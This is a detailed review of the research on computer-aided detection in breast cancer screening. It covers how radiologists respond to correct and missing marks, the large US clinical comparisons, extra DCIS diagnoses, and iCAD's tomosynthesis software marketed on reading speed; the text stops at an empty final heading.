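In the laboratory experiment *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system*, CAD reduced the average time to read a set of digital mammograms from 127.1 minutes to 104.3. No patient depended on those readings, so readers could use the marks as a shortcut without putting anyone at risk. The studies of clinical mammograms consistently found that CAD took extra time. Unlike some of the newer software, early CAD did not speed up mammogram reading in the United States.

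### One useful mark among thousands

Most of that extra time went on marks that were wrong. Lehman and colleagues estimated that if CAD raised sensitivity by 20%, the most favourable assumption, radiologists would find one more cancer per 1,000 women (five or six instead of four or five) and would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks, or two to four per woman. The average in Schwartz and colleagues' sample, 2.8 marks per mammogram, is within that range.

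At 23 seconds per woman, checking the marks for 1,000 women takes 6.4 hours and finds one extra cancer. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms a day would see 100 to 200 false marks a day and, about once a month, a mark that revealed a cancer they would have missed. Even if CAD marked each of the five or six cancers among those 1,000 women once, only about one mark in 330 to 800 would be on a cancer.

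Radiologists have good reason to expect any given mark to be false, and this makes them more likely to dismiss the rare one that is right. The absence of marks, on the other hand, does carry some information. Suppose that CAD marks 90% of cancers, the highest figure that Alberdi and colleagues cite, and leaves 22% of healthy women with no marks, about the share of unmarked mammograms in Schwartz and colleagues' sample. If five of 1,000 women have cancer:

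| | Healthy women | Women with cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 219 | At most 0.5 | At most 0.23% |
| At least one mark | 776 | At least 4.5 | About 0.6% |
| All | 995 | 5 | 0.5% |

A mark anywhere on the mammogram barely changes the chance of cancer, but a woman whose mammogram has no marks has less than half the average chance. Alberdi and colleagues therefore argue in their handbook chapter that telling radiologists to disregard missing marks altogether would be a mistake, and that radiologists might be unable to do so anyway. But in this example up to one in 440 of the women without marks would still have cancer, and a radiologist who treats the absence of marks as proof of health would miss them.

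### An average that hid opposite effects

Some experiments found that the marks made no difference overall. According to Lehman and colleagues, Cole and colleagues (2014) used digital mammograms from a large American trial and concluded that the marks did not influence radiologists overall, for better or worse. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity* (Taylor, Champness and colleagues, 2005) reported a similar result from Britain. Fifty readers judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, once with CAD and once without, and neither their sensitivity nor their specificity changed significantly.

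Alberdi and colleagues then reanalysed the British data, looking at cancers that the same reader recalled on one occasion but not the other.

| | Recalled only with CAD | Recalled only without CAD | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers CAD marked correctly | 147 | 113 | +34 |
| Cancers CAD failed to mark | 73 | 89 | −16 |
| All cancers | 220 | 202 | +18 |

These are counts of decisions, out of about 3,000 in each condition. Some of the changes are inconsistency, since people often judge the same image differently the second time. But readers did better with CAD when its marks were right and worse when they were wrong, and the difference between the two groups of cancers was statistically significant (p = 0.027). So the readers were paying attention to the marks even though their average results hardly changed.

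In the same data, readers often dismissed correct marks. Without CAD they missed cancers 741 times, and in 314 of those cases CAD had marked the right spot. If they had acted on all 314 marks, and still found everything they found unaided, their miss rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 14.3%. They recalled the woman in only 147 of the 314 cases and cleared her in the other 167.

Even with the reanalysis, Cole and colleagues may well be right that the average effect was nil, but that wouldn't show that radiologists used their judgement independently of the software. Taylor and colleagues warned that marks might have effects in routine use that an experiment could not detect. One reason is that a third of the cases in their own experiment were cancers, compared with about five in 1,000 in real screening, and people who expect to find cancer may search harder.

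### Cancers the software left unmarked

The British trial included too few cancers that CAD had missed to measure well how such misses affected readers, so the same researchers designed a test with more of them. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with CAD. Thirty were cancers, and CAD had failed to mark 20 of those correctly. The readers had all taken part in the earlier trial, where CAD had marked most cancers, and nobody told them that it would do worse this time.

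They recalled only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply difficult, the researchers gave them to 19 other readers without CAD, who recalled 68%. Experienced readers then judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram. Without those six, the results were as follows:

| What CAD had done | Cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
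|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only other spots | 9 | 55% | 67% |
| Marked nothing | 5 | 33% | 54% |

The largest gap, 21 percentage points, is for cancers on mammograms with no marks. It is based on only five cancers and probably overstates the harm. Different people read with and without CAD, and the researchers could not assign them at random because they planned the comparison only after seeing the surprising first result. The group without CAD also did nine points better on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which suggests that they were more skilled or more willing to recall. Subtracting those nine points leaves about 12 points that the missing marks might explain.

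Some of the readers do not seem to have noticed how badly CAD was doing. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards. Of those ten, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the original trial, and five thought the marks had been more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

Taplin and colleagues (2006) avoided comparing different people by testing the same radiologists with and without CAD. Patient Care Online reported that 19 radiologists read the same 341 mammograms both ways, in sessions six months apart. Of the cancers that appeared within a year, they found 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. The totals were again similar, but radiologists using CAD were less likely to judge a visible mass abnormal if CAD had left it unmarked. Lehman and colleagues found lower sensitivity with CAD among radiologists who worked both with and without it, and cited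 this result when discussing possible reasons.

### Less searching or false reassurance

A radiologist might miss a cancer that CAD did not mark for two main reasons. One is reduced scrutiny, where they search the unmarked area less thoroughly. The other is misplaced trust, where they search as usual and see the cancer, but are unsure about it and decide it is harmless because CAD did not mark it. Both are automation bias, but a rule that gave radiologists more time would do little about misplaced trust.

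The observations of British readers support misplaced trust as an explanation, since some readers noticed a feature and then cited the missing mark as a reason not to recall the patient. Stamatia Destounis, an American radiologist, told Diagnostic Imaging that a radiologist who was undecided about a spot might decide against further tests because CAD had not marked it. In one study, CAD marked 65% of masses in only one of the two views of the breast. In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues considered reduced attention plausible, but reported no evidence of it in the trial or in their own experiments.

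They later went through 5,839 reports from the British trial to see which spots readers had reported, not just whom they had recalled, and described the results in their handbook chapter. When CAD had not marked a cancer, readers using CAD were less likely to report the spot at all, and less likely to call it malignant if they did. Calling it malignant less often is a change of judgement. A spot missing from the report is ambiguous, because the reader may have overlooked it or seen it and dismissed it without writing anything down. Researchers would need to track readers' eyes to tell which had happened.

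The best evidence of reduced scrutiny comes from a laboratory experiment by Zheng and colleagues. Seven radiologists read mammograms without marks and in four conditions where the researchers varied how many cancers the marks missed and how many marks were false. When the marks were less accurate, the radiologists missed more cancers in unmarked areas. Reassurance from the absence of a mark does not explain this well on its own, since less accurate marks give radiologists less reason to trust an unmarked area. The false marks may have drawn time and attention away from the rest of the image. If so, a radiologist could spend longer on a mammogram and still examine much of it less carefully.

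### Weaker and stronger readers

The effect also seems to depend on who is reading. In their reanalysis of the British trial, Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's skill without CAD as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A reader who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76. They measured each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without CAD.

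CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 weaker readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, a gain of about 32 correct recalls across 1,980 decisions (44 readers × 45 cancers). It lowered the sensitivity of the six strongest readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest cancers, but this was a loss of only about 13 correct recalls because it covered just 90 decisions (6 readers × 15 cancers).

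One explanation is that CAD tended to mark the cancers that people also found easy. Weaker readers sometimes missed these and could benefit from a mark, while the strongest readers rarely needed one. CAD was often wrong on the hardest cancers too, and there it could mislead only the strongest readers, because the others would have been wrong without it.

This finding is weaker evidence than the trial's overall result. Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they chose the cutoffs for grouping readers and cancers after seeing the data. They also ranked readers on the same unaided readings that they then compared with the CAD readings. Readers who rank high partly through luck will usually do worse the next time, with or without CAD. They considered this effect and thought it had little influence, because a reader's skill score was not significantly correlated with their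 sensitivity. Since the strongest group had only six readers, repeating the experiment would provide stronger evidence than that check.

### Wrong suggestions from newer software

Early CAD only marked spots, but newer software can suggest a conclusion, and a wrong conclusion has much larger effects than a wrong mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

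| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that they deferred to the suggestion, but not whether they looked at the images less carefully. It compared their accuracy with wrong suggestions to their accuracy with correct ones, so the drop is probably larger than it would be in a comparison with radiologists working without suggestions. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong after a run of correct ones, a pattern that may not resemble any product in use.

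Warnings do not reliably prevent this. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (2026), clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice even when researchers had told them the system was unreliable.

The scoring in these experiments can also exaggerate automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), researchers gave trainee radiologists some deliberately wrong AI interpretations of breast images and counted automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the wrong one. This count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake alone, so a count of this kind needs a comparison with unaided readings.

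Asking people why they changed their minds shows more directly whether they looked again or deferred to the software. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainees first rated mammograms without AI and then reassessed them with its output. When they changed a rating, some said that the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and a similar number said that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they had not necessarily seen anything new in the image.

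## What the studies found for patients

When the same radiologist read each mammogram before and after seeing CAD's marks, the marks raised the number of cancers found by 7% to 20%. Researchers who compared separate groups of women screened with and without CAD found no increase in invasive cancers detected, somewhat more DCIS and, in some studies, more false alarms. These group comparisons are better evidence about everyday practice, although they can miss a small benefit.

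### The same radiologist before and after the marks

The claim that CAD raises detection by 20% comes from Freer and Ulissey's 2001 study of 12,860 women at a Texas breast centre. A radiologist recorded a decision on each mammogram, immediately looked at CAD's marks and then recorded a final decision. *Screening mammograms* (Morton, Whaley and colleagues, 2006) used the same design on 21,349 mammograms from 18,096 women.

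| | Freer and Ulissey | Morton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found before seeing the marks | 41 | 105 |
| Cancers added after seeing the marks | 8 (19.5%) | 8 (7.6%) |
| Recall rate before the marks | 6.5% | 9.84% |
| Recall rate after the marks | 7.7% | 10.77% |
| Extra recalls | About 154 | 199 |
| Extra recalls per extra cancer | About 19 | 25 |

In each study, computer-aided detection helped radiologists find eight more cancers. The percentage gains differ mainly because the Texas radiologists found only 3.2 cancers per 1,000 women unaided, compared with 4.9 per 1,000 mammograms in the other study. Eight is also a small number, so the true gain in Texas, allowing for chance, could have been from about 8% to 38%.

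Few of the extra recalls led to unnecessary biopsies. Morton and colleagues counted 21 more biopsies, 13 of them on women without cancer. The share of biopsies that revealed cancer hardly changed in either study. Freer and Ulissey reported that the share of cancers at stage 0 (DCIS) or stage I rose from 73% to 78%, or from 30 of 41 cancers to 38 of 49, so all eight additional cancers were at an early stage.

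Freer told a radiology conference that no other new technology had raised his centre's detection rate by 20% at one time, according to CancerNetwork. Ulissey's centre also sold CAD processing to other practices, so it had a financial interest in a favourable result.

Later results were more modest. Health Imaging reported that Robyn Birdwell and colleagues at Stanford found 7.4% more cancers with CAD among 8,682 women, which at normal detection rates is two or three cancers. Ellis, a radiologist in Wisconsin, wrote in *Breast CAD marketing exceeds real results* that in several studies of experienced breast radiologists, CAD helped find one more cancer per 4,000 to 6,000 women. The rate was about one per 1,600 in Freer and Ulissey's study and one per 2,700 in the study by Morton and colleagues. Ellis argued that the better the radiologist, the less CAD could add.

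### Why this design favours the software

In these studies the number of cancers could only rise, because radiologists were not supposed to withdraw a recall after seeing the marks.

A more serious problem is that the baseline is a radiologist who knows the marks will appear in a moment, rather than one working without CAD. Suppose 50 women have a cancer visible on their mammograms, and a radiologist with no software would find 42. With CAD, the same radiologist looks a little less carefully at first and finds 39, then finds two more from the marks. The researchers would report a gain of 5%, from 39 to 41, even though the radiologist would have found one more cancer without the software. A less careful first look leaves more cancers for CAD to find, which makes CAD appear more useful.

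The bias could also run the other way, because radiologists who know that researchers are recording their unaided decisions may try harder than usual, leaving CAD less to add. Some of the gain may come simply from looking at the image twice. The researchers could not detect either problem, because they had no comparison group of women whose radiologists worked without CAD.

### Comparing practice with and without CAD

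In 2004, Gur and colleagues compared cancer detection before and after an academic practice with 24 radiologists introduced CAD. Without CAD, the radiologists read 56,432 screening mammograms and found 3.49 cancers per 1,000. With CAD, they read 59,139 and found 3.55 per 1,000, an increase of 1.7% (95% confidence interval from an 11% fall to a 19% rise). The recall rate was 11.4% both times. Gur and colleagues therefore had no evidence of a benefit, but couldn't rule out a gain like the one in Morton and colleagues' study.

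In 2007 Joshua Fenton and colleagues reported that CAD had made mammography less accurate. They studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, and their recall rate rose from 10.1% to 13.2% while biopsies rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers detected hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000. Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD led to 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer detected, far more than the 19 to 25 recalls in the before-and-after studies.

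Ferris Hall, who wrote the accompanying editorial, called the study the most comprehensive analysis of CAD in breast screening to date and found its results surprising and disappointing, according to MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy*. But only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so the rise in sensitivity from 80.4% to 84.0% could easily have been due to chance. Fenton and colleagues calculated that a reliable answer would take about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

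Radiologists can find more cancers by recalling more women, so researchers need to look at sensitivity and specificity together. Fenton and colleagues did this with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a radiologist would rate a random mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than a random one without. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, they estimated 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, a statistically significant drop.

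The problem looks smaller in the unadjusted figures from the seven facilities. A simple measure of how well someone separates two groups is d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity), where z converts a proportion into a distance along the normal curve. It fell from about 2.15 before CAD to about 2.13 afterwards. The radiologists had become more willing to recall women, but by this measure they were hardly any worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue.

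*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers* reports a laboratory test in which 19 radiologists read 120 old screening mammograms. All had originally been judged negative, but 31 came from women who later developed interval cancers. With CAD, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the healthy women instead of 16.9%. All 19 recalled more often, and d′, a measure of how well they could tell cancer from healthy tissue, was about 0.5 with or without CAD. They could probably have found the extra cancers without the software by recalling more readily.

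Two reviews in 2008 combined the available studies and gave different impressions. According to Lehman and colleagues, Taylor and Potts pooled ten studies and concluded that CAD significantly increased recalls without significantly improving detection. The ECRI Institute, which evaluates medical technology, combined seven studies covering 392,015 women. Its analyst Meredith Noble told DOTmed that CAD catches some cancers that a single radiologist would have missed. Pooling reduces chance errors but doesn't correct bias in the studies themselves, so neither review could settle the argument over study design.

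Fenton, Abraham and colleagues (2011) repeated the comparison with far more data in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice*. They used 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women in seven states. Twenty-five of the 90 facilities used CAD, for an average of 27.5 months. The study included 1,013 women with cancer who had been screened with CAD, according to NEJM Clinician, more than six times as many as in the 2007 study.

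The increase in false alarms was much smaller this time. At facilities that introduced CAD, the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That is five more women recalled per 1,000, compared with 31 more per 1,000 in the earlier study. Sensitivity again showed no clear change. The invasive cancers that radiologists found with CAD were no smaller, no less advanced and no less likely to have spread to the lymph nodes than those they found without it.

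### The largest comparison on digital mammograms

In 2015, Lehman and colleagues addressed two possible objections to these results, that they came from old film equipment and that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. Their 625,625 mammograms were all digital and were read by 271 radiologists at 66 facilities between 2003 and 2009. Their results did not change when they excluded each radiologist's first year of using CAD.

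| | With CAD | Without CAD | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% | 0.81 (0.60–1.10) |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% | 1.02 (0.94–1.11) |
| Recall rate | 8.7% | 9.1% | 0.96 (0.89–1.04) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.06 | 4.10 | 0.99 (0.84–1.15) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 1.14 (0.87–1.50) |

An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without CAD, and 1 means no difference. Every interval in the table includes 1, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The upper limit for cancers found is 1.15, so the study could have missed a benefit of up to roughly 15% more cancers. That limit is hard to reconcile with the 20% gain in Texas, but it is consistent with the 7.6% that Morton and colleagues reported.

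The two groups of women differed in ethnicity. Of the mammograms read with CAD, 83% were from non-Hispanic white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for ethnicity, age and several other factors, but 2 Minute Medicine pointed out that other differences may have remained. It also noted that the researchers did not look at which CAD software the facilities used. Lehman and colleagues could not adjust for the radiologists' experience, so they compared results with and without CAD among the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways.

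These radiologists had lower sensitivity with CAD (83.3%) than without it (89.6%), with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Their specificity was about the same. In Group Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015), Lehman suggested that radiologists might be "overly dependent on the technology" and ignore suspicious spots that CAD had not marked.

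This is the most worrying result in any of the comparisons, but it depends on few cancers. The 107 radiologists used CAD for most of their mammograms and together read only 45,990 without it. At the study's overall rate of about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, those would include around 230 cancers, or about two per radiologist. With a sensitivity of 89.6%, the radiologists missed about 24 of them. At 83.3%, they would have missed about 39, or roughly 15 more.

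The mammograms read without CAD may also have been unusual. Some came from a different site with different patients, and others may date from before a site bought CAD. In this analysis, Lehman and colleagues adjusted for age, ethnicity and the time since the last mammogram, but not for breast density or the year. The confidence interval, with an upper limit of 0.97, only just excludes no difference. They advised caution because this was a subgroup analysis. The result fits the experiments on cancers that CAD left unmarked, which makes it more believable, but it needs to be repeated with more unaided readings.

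### More DCIS, but not more invasive cancer

In each of the larger American comparisons, CAD's apparent effect was greater for DCIS than for invasive cancer. *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (Fenton, Xing and colleagues, 2013) has the most precise figures, from 409,459 mammograms of Medicare enrollees aged 67 to 89.

| Study and measure | DCIS | Invasive cancer |
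|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues, 2007: cases found per 1,000, before and after CAD | 1.17 and 1.57 | 2.98 and 2.63 |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2011: odds ratio for sensitivity | 1.55 (0.83–2.91) | 0.96 (0.75–1.24) |
| Fenton and colleagues, 2013: odds ratio for a diagnosis within a year | 1.17 (1.11–1.23) | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) |
| Lehman and colleagues: odds ratio for detection | 1.39 (1.03–1.87) | 0.92 (0.77–1.08) |

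Some of these differences could be chance, including both changes in the 2007 rates. But the pattern is consistent, and CAD is good at marking calcifications, which would explain it. In Lehman and colleagues' data, the increase is about one case of DCIS for every 4,000 women screened.

It is unclear whether finding more DCIS helps women. Some cases would become invasive if left alone, but others are harmless, and women diagnosed with those may be treated unnecessarily. Fenton told The ASCO Post that DCIS "progresses slowly, if at all". The risk of unnecessary treatment is greater for older women, who are more likely to die of something else first. According to The ASCO Post, Fenton and colleagues acknowledged both the possible benefit and the possible harm, and called the long-term implications for Medicare patients uncertain.

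If the additional DCIS would otherwise have become invasive, women screened with CAD should have fewer invasive cancers in later years. To test this, researchers would need to follow the women for many years, but these studies followed them for about one year.

### The case for CAD and the replies

Feig, Birdwell and other radiologists defended CAD in letters and articles throughout this period. Lehman and colleagues list them among those who put the gain in sensitivity at 20%. In 2009 *Radiology* published Birdwell's argument that the weight of the evidence supported CAD, followed by a more cautious article, *Can Computer-aided Detection Be Detrimental to Mammographic Interpretation?*, in which Philpotts (2009) urged radiologists to understand CAD's limitations so that they could minimise its possible harms.

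Feig and three colleagues had already disputed Gur's results in 2004, and those results do contain some support for CAD. Among the seven busiest radiologists, detection fell from 3.61 to 3.49 cancers per 1,000. The rate for all 24 rose from 3.49 to 3.55, so the rate for the other 17 must have risen from below 3.49 to above 3.55. CAD may therefore have helped radiologists who read fewer mammograms, as it seemed to help the weaker readers in the British trial. But the change among the busiest seven could easily be due to chance, and splitting results into subgroups after seeing them often produces such patterns.

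Other critics objected to how the large studies measured accuracy. Nishikawa, Giger and colleagues (2012) challenged Fenton's 2011 study in a letter to the journal, which printed a reply from Fenton's team. Levman (2013) reviewed the methods of the clinical studies and argued that comparing a CAD group with a separate control group can understate the benefit of CAD.

This can happen when some missed cancers stay hidden for more than a year. Suppose ten women have cancers visible on their mammograms, and a radiologist without CAD finds eight. One of the two missed cancers causes a lump within a year, and the other causes no symptoms until later. Researchers who follow the women for a year know of nine cancers, so they calculate a sensitivity of 8 in 9, or 89%. In a similar group, a radiologist with CAD also finds the cancer that would have stayed hidden. The researchers now know of ten cancers,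 nine of which the radiologist found, so sensitivity is 90%. The measured sensitivity is only one percentage point higher with CAD, although the radiologist found nine cancers instead of eight.

In Lehman and colleagues' study, radiologists using CAD found 25% more DCIS per 1,000 women, but their sensitivity for DCIS was 93.2%, compared with 94.3% without CAD. Sensitivity probably didn't reflect the extra detection because DCIS rarely causes symptoms, so a case that a radiologist misses seldom comes to light within a year to be counted as a miss.

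The objection therefore holds for sensitivity, but not for the number of cancers found per 1,000 women, which doesn't depend on how long researchers follow the women after screening. CAD did not raise that number for invasive cancer in any of the large comparisons.

However, the detection rate also has a weakness. If CAD let radiologists find every cancer a year earlier, they would find more cancers than usual in the first year. After that they would find about the normal number, because they would already have found the cancers that used to turn up at the next screen. Women would still benefit from the earlier diagnosis, and researchers would see this in the stage of the cancers at diagnosis.

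The evidence on cancer stage at diagnosis is mixed. Fenton's 2011 study found no improvement. In the 2013 study, women with invasive cancer were more likely to be diagnosed at stage I or II, rather than III or IV, if they had been screened with CAD (odds ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.41). This is the best evidence from everyday practice that CAD helped patients.

CAD could have caused that difference by revealing cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed later in the same year. If it had also revealed cancers that were further from causing symptoms, the number of invasive diagnoses should have risen, at least at first, because many women were having their first screen with CAD. The share of these women's mammograms read with it grew from 3.6% to 60.5% during the study. Yet invasive diagnoses did not increase, and the upper end of the confidence interval was a rise of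 only about 3%. Women at clinics with CAD may also have differed from other women in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how promptly they saw a doctor about a lump.

Some defenders accepted the disappointing results but blamed how radiologists used CAD. In AuntMinnie's *Ignoring breast CAD detections cuts sensitivity*, Stamatia Destounis said novices tend to believe the marks, whereas experts have made up their minds before they turn CAD on. On this view, the software finds cancers that radiologists then wrongly dismiss. The experiments on reading support her, but this is a weak defence of CAD because a mark the radiologist dismisses doesn't help the patient. Lehman and colleagues acknowledged that CAD might do better if radiologists were suitably trained to use it.

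Individual radiologists also relied on their own experience. One radiologist, Poller, told Diagnostic Imaging in 2007 that 68% of biopsies at his centre had been false positives before CAD and about the same share afterwards. Applied Radiology's *Why CAD is here to stay* (2011) reported that many radiologists would not read mammograms without CAD. Radiologists can easily remember a cancer that a CAD mark revealed, but they cannot notice the cancers they would have found by looking harder.

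### Whether CAD did harm

The evidence that CAD harmed women, rather than just failing to help them, is strongest for false alarms, although the findings vary. Recalls rose sharply in Fenton's 2007 study and slightly in the 2011 one, while Gur and Lehman found no increase. Among the Medicare enrollees without breast cancer, CAD raised the odds of a biopsy by 10% and of a further mammogram by 28%. The increase in recalls may have faded as clinics switched to digital equipment and radiologists got used to the marks, but nobody tested that explanation.

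Evidence that CAD caused radiologists to miss cancers is weaker. It comes mainly from Lehman's 107 radiologists and a separate analysis in the same study, which put the area under the curve at 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without it. That analysis included radiologists who always or never used CAD, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the radiologists. None of the studies counted deaths. Fenton and colleagues said only that CAD "may have little or no impact on breast cancer mortality", as quoted in MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*.

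The comparisons also do not show whether payment affected the radiologists' work. None of the researchers recorded what a clinic or radiologist earned from CAD, compared radiologists who used the same software under different fees, or timed the readings. Lehman told HealthDay that some centres might feel CAD sped up their work, but that her study had not looked at this.

The comparisons also did not measure effort, such as how much of each image a radiologist examined. The researchers did not record which cancers CAD had marked, so radiologists could have read less carefully without changing the detection rate.

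## Software sold on faster reading after the fee ended

Companies were already promoting mammography software as a way to read faster before Medicare's separate fee ended, mainly because tomosynthesis takes much longer to read than two-dimensional images. When the fee ended, faster reading was the only financial reason left to buy the software. In laboratory studies, radiologists using the newer programs read tomosynthesis 7% to 53% faster, and their accuracy stayed the same or improved. Nobody seems to have measured whether they use the saved time for harder cases or for more cases.

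With an add-on payment, a clinic earned money each time it ran the software, even if the software slowed the radiologist down. Under bundled payment, the clinic gains only if the software saves labour, attracts patients, or brings in money from someone other than the insurer. Companies started promising speed before Medicare bundled the fee in January 2017, which suggests that payment alone did not drive the market.

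### Why tomosynthesis made time scarce

A tomosynthesis examination produces a stack of thin image slices through the breast, and the radiologist has to scroll through all of them. Yee's *Adding tomo to mammography boosts reading time* reports that Pragya Dang and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital timed ten radiologists on 3,665 routine screening examinations in 2012 and 2013. The radiologists read 34 cases an hour with two-dimensional images alone and 24 an hour when they also had tomosynthesis, and the average reading time rose from 1.9 minutes to 2.8. At those rates, reading 240 mammograms would take a radiologist about seven hours without tomosynthesis and ten hours with it.

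Other researchers measured different reading times but a similar increase. In *A comparison of reading times in full-field digital mammography*, four radiologists took a median of 66 seconds for tomosynthesis and 17 for two-dimensional images, excluding the time to display the images and write the report. In a Norwegian trial described in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, the median for clearly normal examinations was 62 seconds with tomosynthesis and 25 with two-dimensional images. Tomosynthesis therefore added 37 to 54 seconds per examination across the three studies, about twice as much as checking early CAD's marks had added.

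### Speed as a selling point before 2017

The annual reports of iCAD, a New Hampshire company that sold CAD throughout this period, show how its sales argument changed. In its *Form 10-K* for 2014, iCAD told investors that insurers paid for CAD, which "provides economic support for the acquisition of CAD products". It also said that CAD for tomosynthesis could help radiologists manage the extra work caused by the large sets of images. In its annual report for 2015, iCAD said its tomosynthesis software had significantly reduced reading time in early trials, with no change in radiologists' performance.

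iCAD finished developing that software in 2015 and launched it in Europe in April 2016, according to its *Form 10-K* for 2016. It applied for American approval the same month (FDA, 2017) and received it on 24 March 2017, less than three months after the separate fee ended. iCAD had designed and tested the software while Medicare was still paying extra for CAD, so the product was not a response to bundling.

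The European launch is a useful comparison because European clinics had never received Medicare's fee. iCAD acknowledged selling less CAD in Europe than in the United States, and told investors it expected tomosynthesis software to do better there because it would reduce reading time. Without a fee to offset the price, a company would naturally emphasise saved labour.

Payment may still have influenced the design. Medicare's fee had been shrinking, and iCAD listed changes in Medicare payment among its business risks, so its managers had reason to prepare for a market without the fee. iCAD also dropped the passage about insurers supporting CAD purchases from its report for 2016. But tomosynthesis would have created demand for faster reading whatever happened to the fee. iCAD estimated that about 25% of the American market had converted to tomosynthesis in 2016, and 36% of machines were tomosynthesis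 units by 2018. Bundling probably strengthened a change that tomosynthesis had started. This history covers only one company, and others may have reacted more directly to the loss of the fee.

### The first approval for faster reading

iCAD's PowerLook Tomo Detection was the first detection software that the FDA approved for concurrent use in mammography. It searches the slices for masses and similar abnormalities, then blends up to five suspicious areas from each stack into the flat summary image that the radiologist sees first. The radiologist can jump from a suspicious area to the slice it came from. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017) gives an idea of how much this helps. A radiologist who knew where the cancers were judged that 27 of 52 were visible enough to detect on the ordinary summary image, compared with 47 of 52 on the enhanced one.

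In the main study, 20 radiologists read 240 old cases, 61 of them cancers, with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software reduced average reading time by 29.2%, or 19.6 seconds (95% confidence interval 12.6 to 26.6 seconds). The area under the curve, which measures how well radiologists separate cancer from healthy tissue, was 0.841 without the software and 0.850 with it. Sensitivity rose from 84.7% to 87.1% and specificity fell from 52.7% to 50.9%.

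To succeed, iCAD had to show that reading became faster and that the area under the curve had not fallen by more than 0.05, but not that radiologists found more cancers. That margin is generous, since Fenton and colleagues in 2007 attributed a drop of about the same size to early CAD. The result was much better than required, with a confidence interval from a loss of 0.012 to a gain of 0.030.

The FDA treated the saved time as a benefit to patients in general, because "the radiologist is able to review more patient images". It acknowledged that radiologists might trust the software too much when it found nothing and miss cancers, but reasoned that the radiologist always makes the final decision. That is weak protection, since radiologists also made the final decision in the experiments where early CAD misled them.

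The study includes a small test of that risk. This version of the software could not detect calcifications, so it gave no help with the 13 cancers that appeared only as calcifications. Radiologists found 88.1% of these without the software and 87.3% with it, a difference of about two readings out of 260. If they had skimmed wherever the software showed nothing, they should have missed more. But 13 cancers are too few to settle this, and radiologists who know that a program cannot detect calcifications have a reason to look for them carefully. They may be less careful about masses, which they expect the program to find.

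Several features of the study make the time saving hard to apply to a clinic:

- The radiologists knew that researchers were timing them and that the software was supposed to make them faster.
- They had no earlier mammograms or patient histories to consult, and the clock stopped before they recorded their findings.
- They recalled nearly half of the women without cancer, compared with less than a tenth in American practice.
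- iCAD analysed speed and accuracy separately, so a fast reading that missed a cancer still counted towards the time saved.

At the pace Dang and colleagues measured, 19.6 seconds is about 12% of a reading, not 29%. It is also unclear how radiologists saved that time. The FDA's instructions still require them to review the whole set of images. They might have reached the right slice sooner, with no loss of care, or scrolled through the rest less thoroughly.

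### Later studies of speed and accuracy

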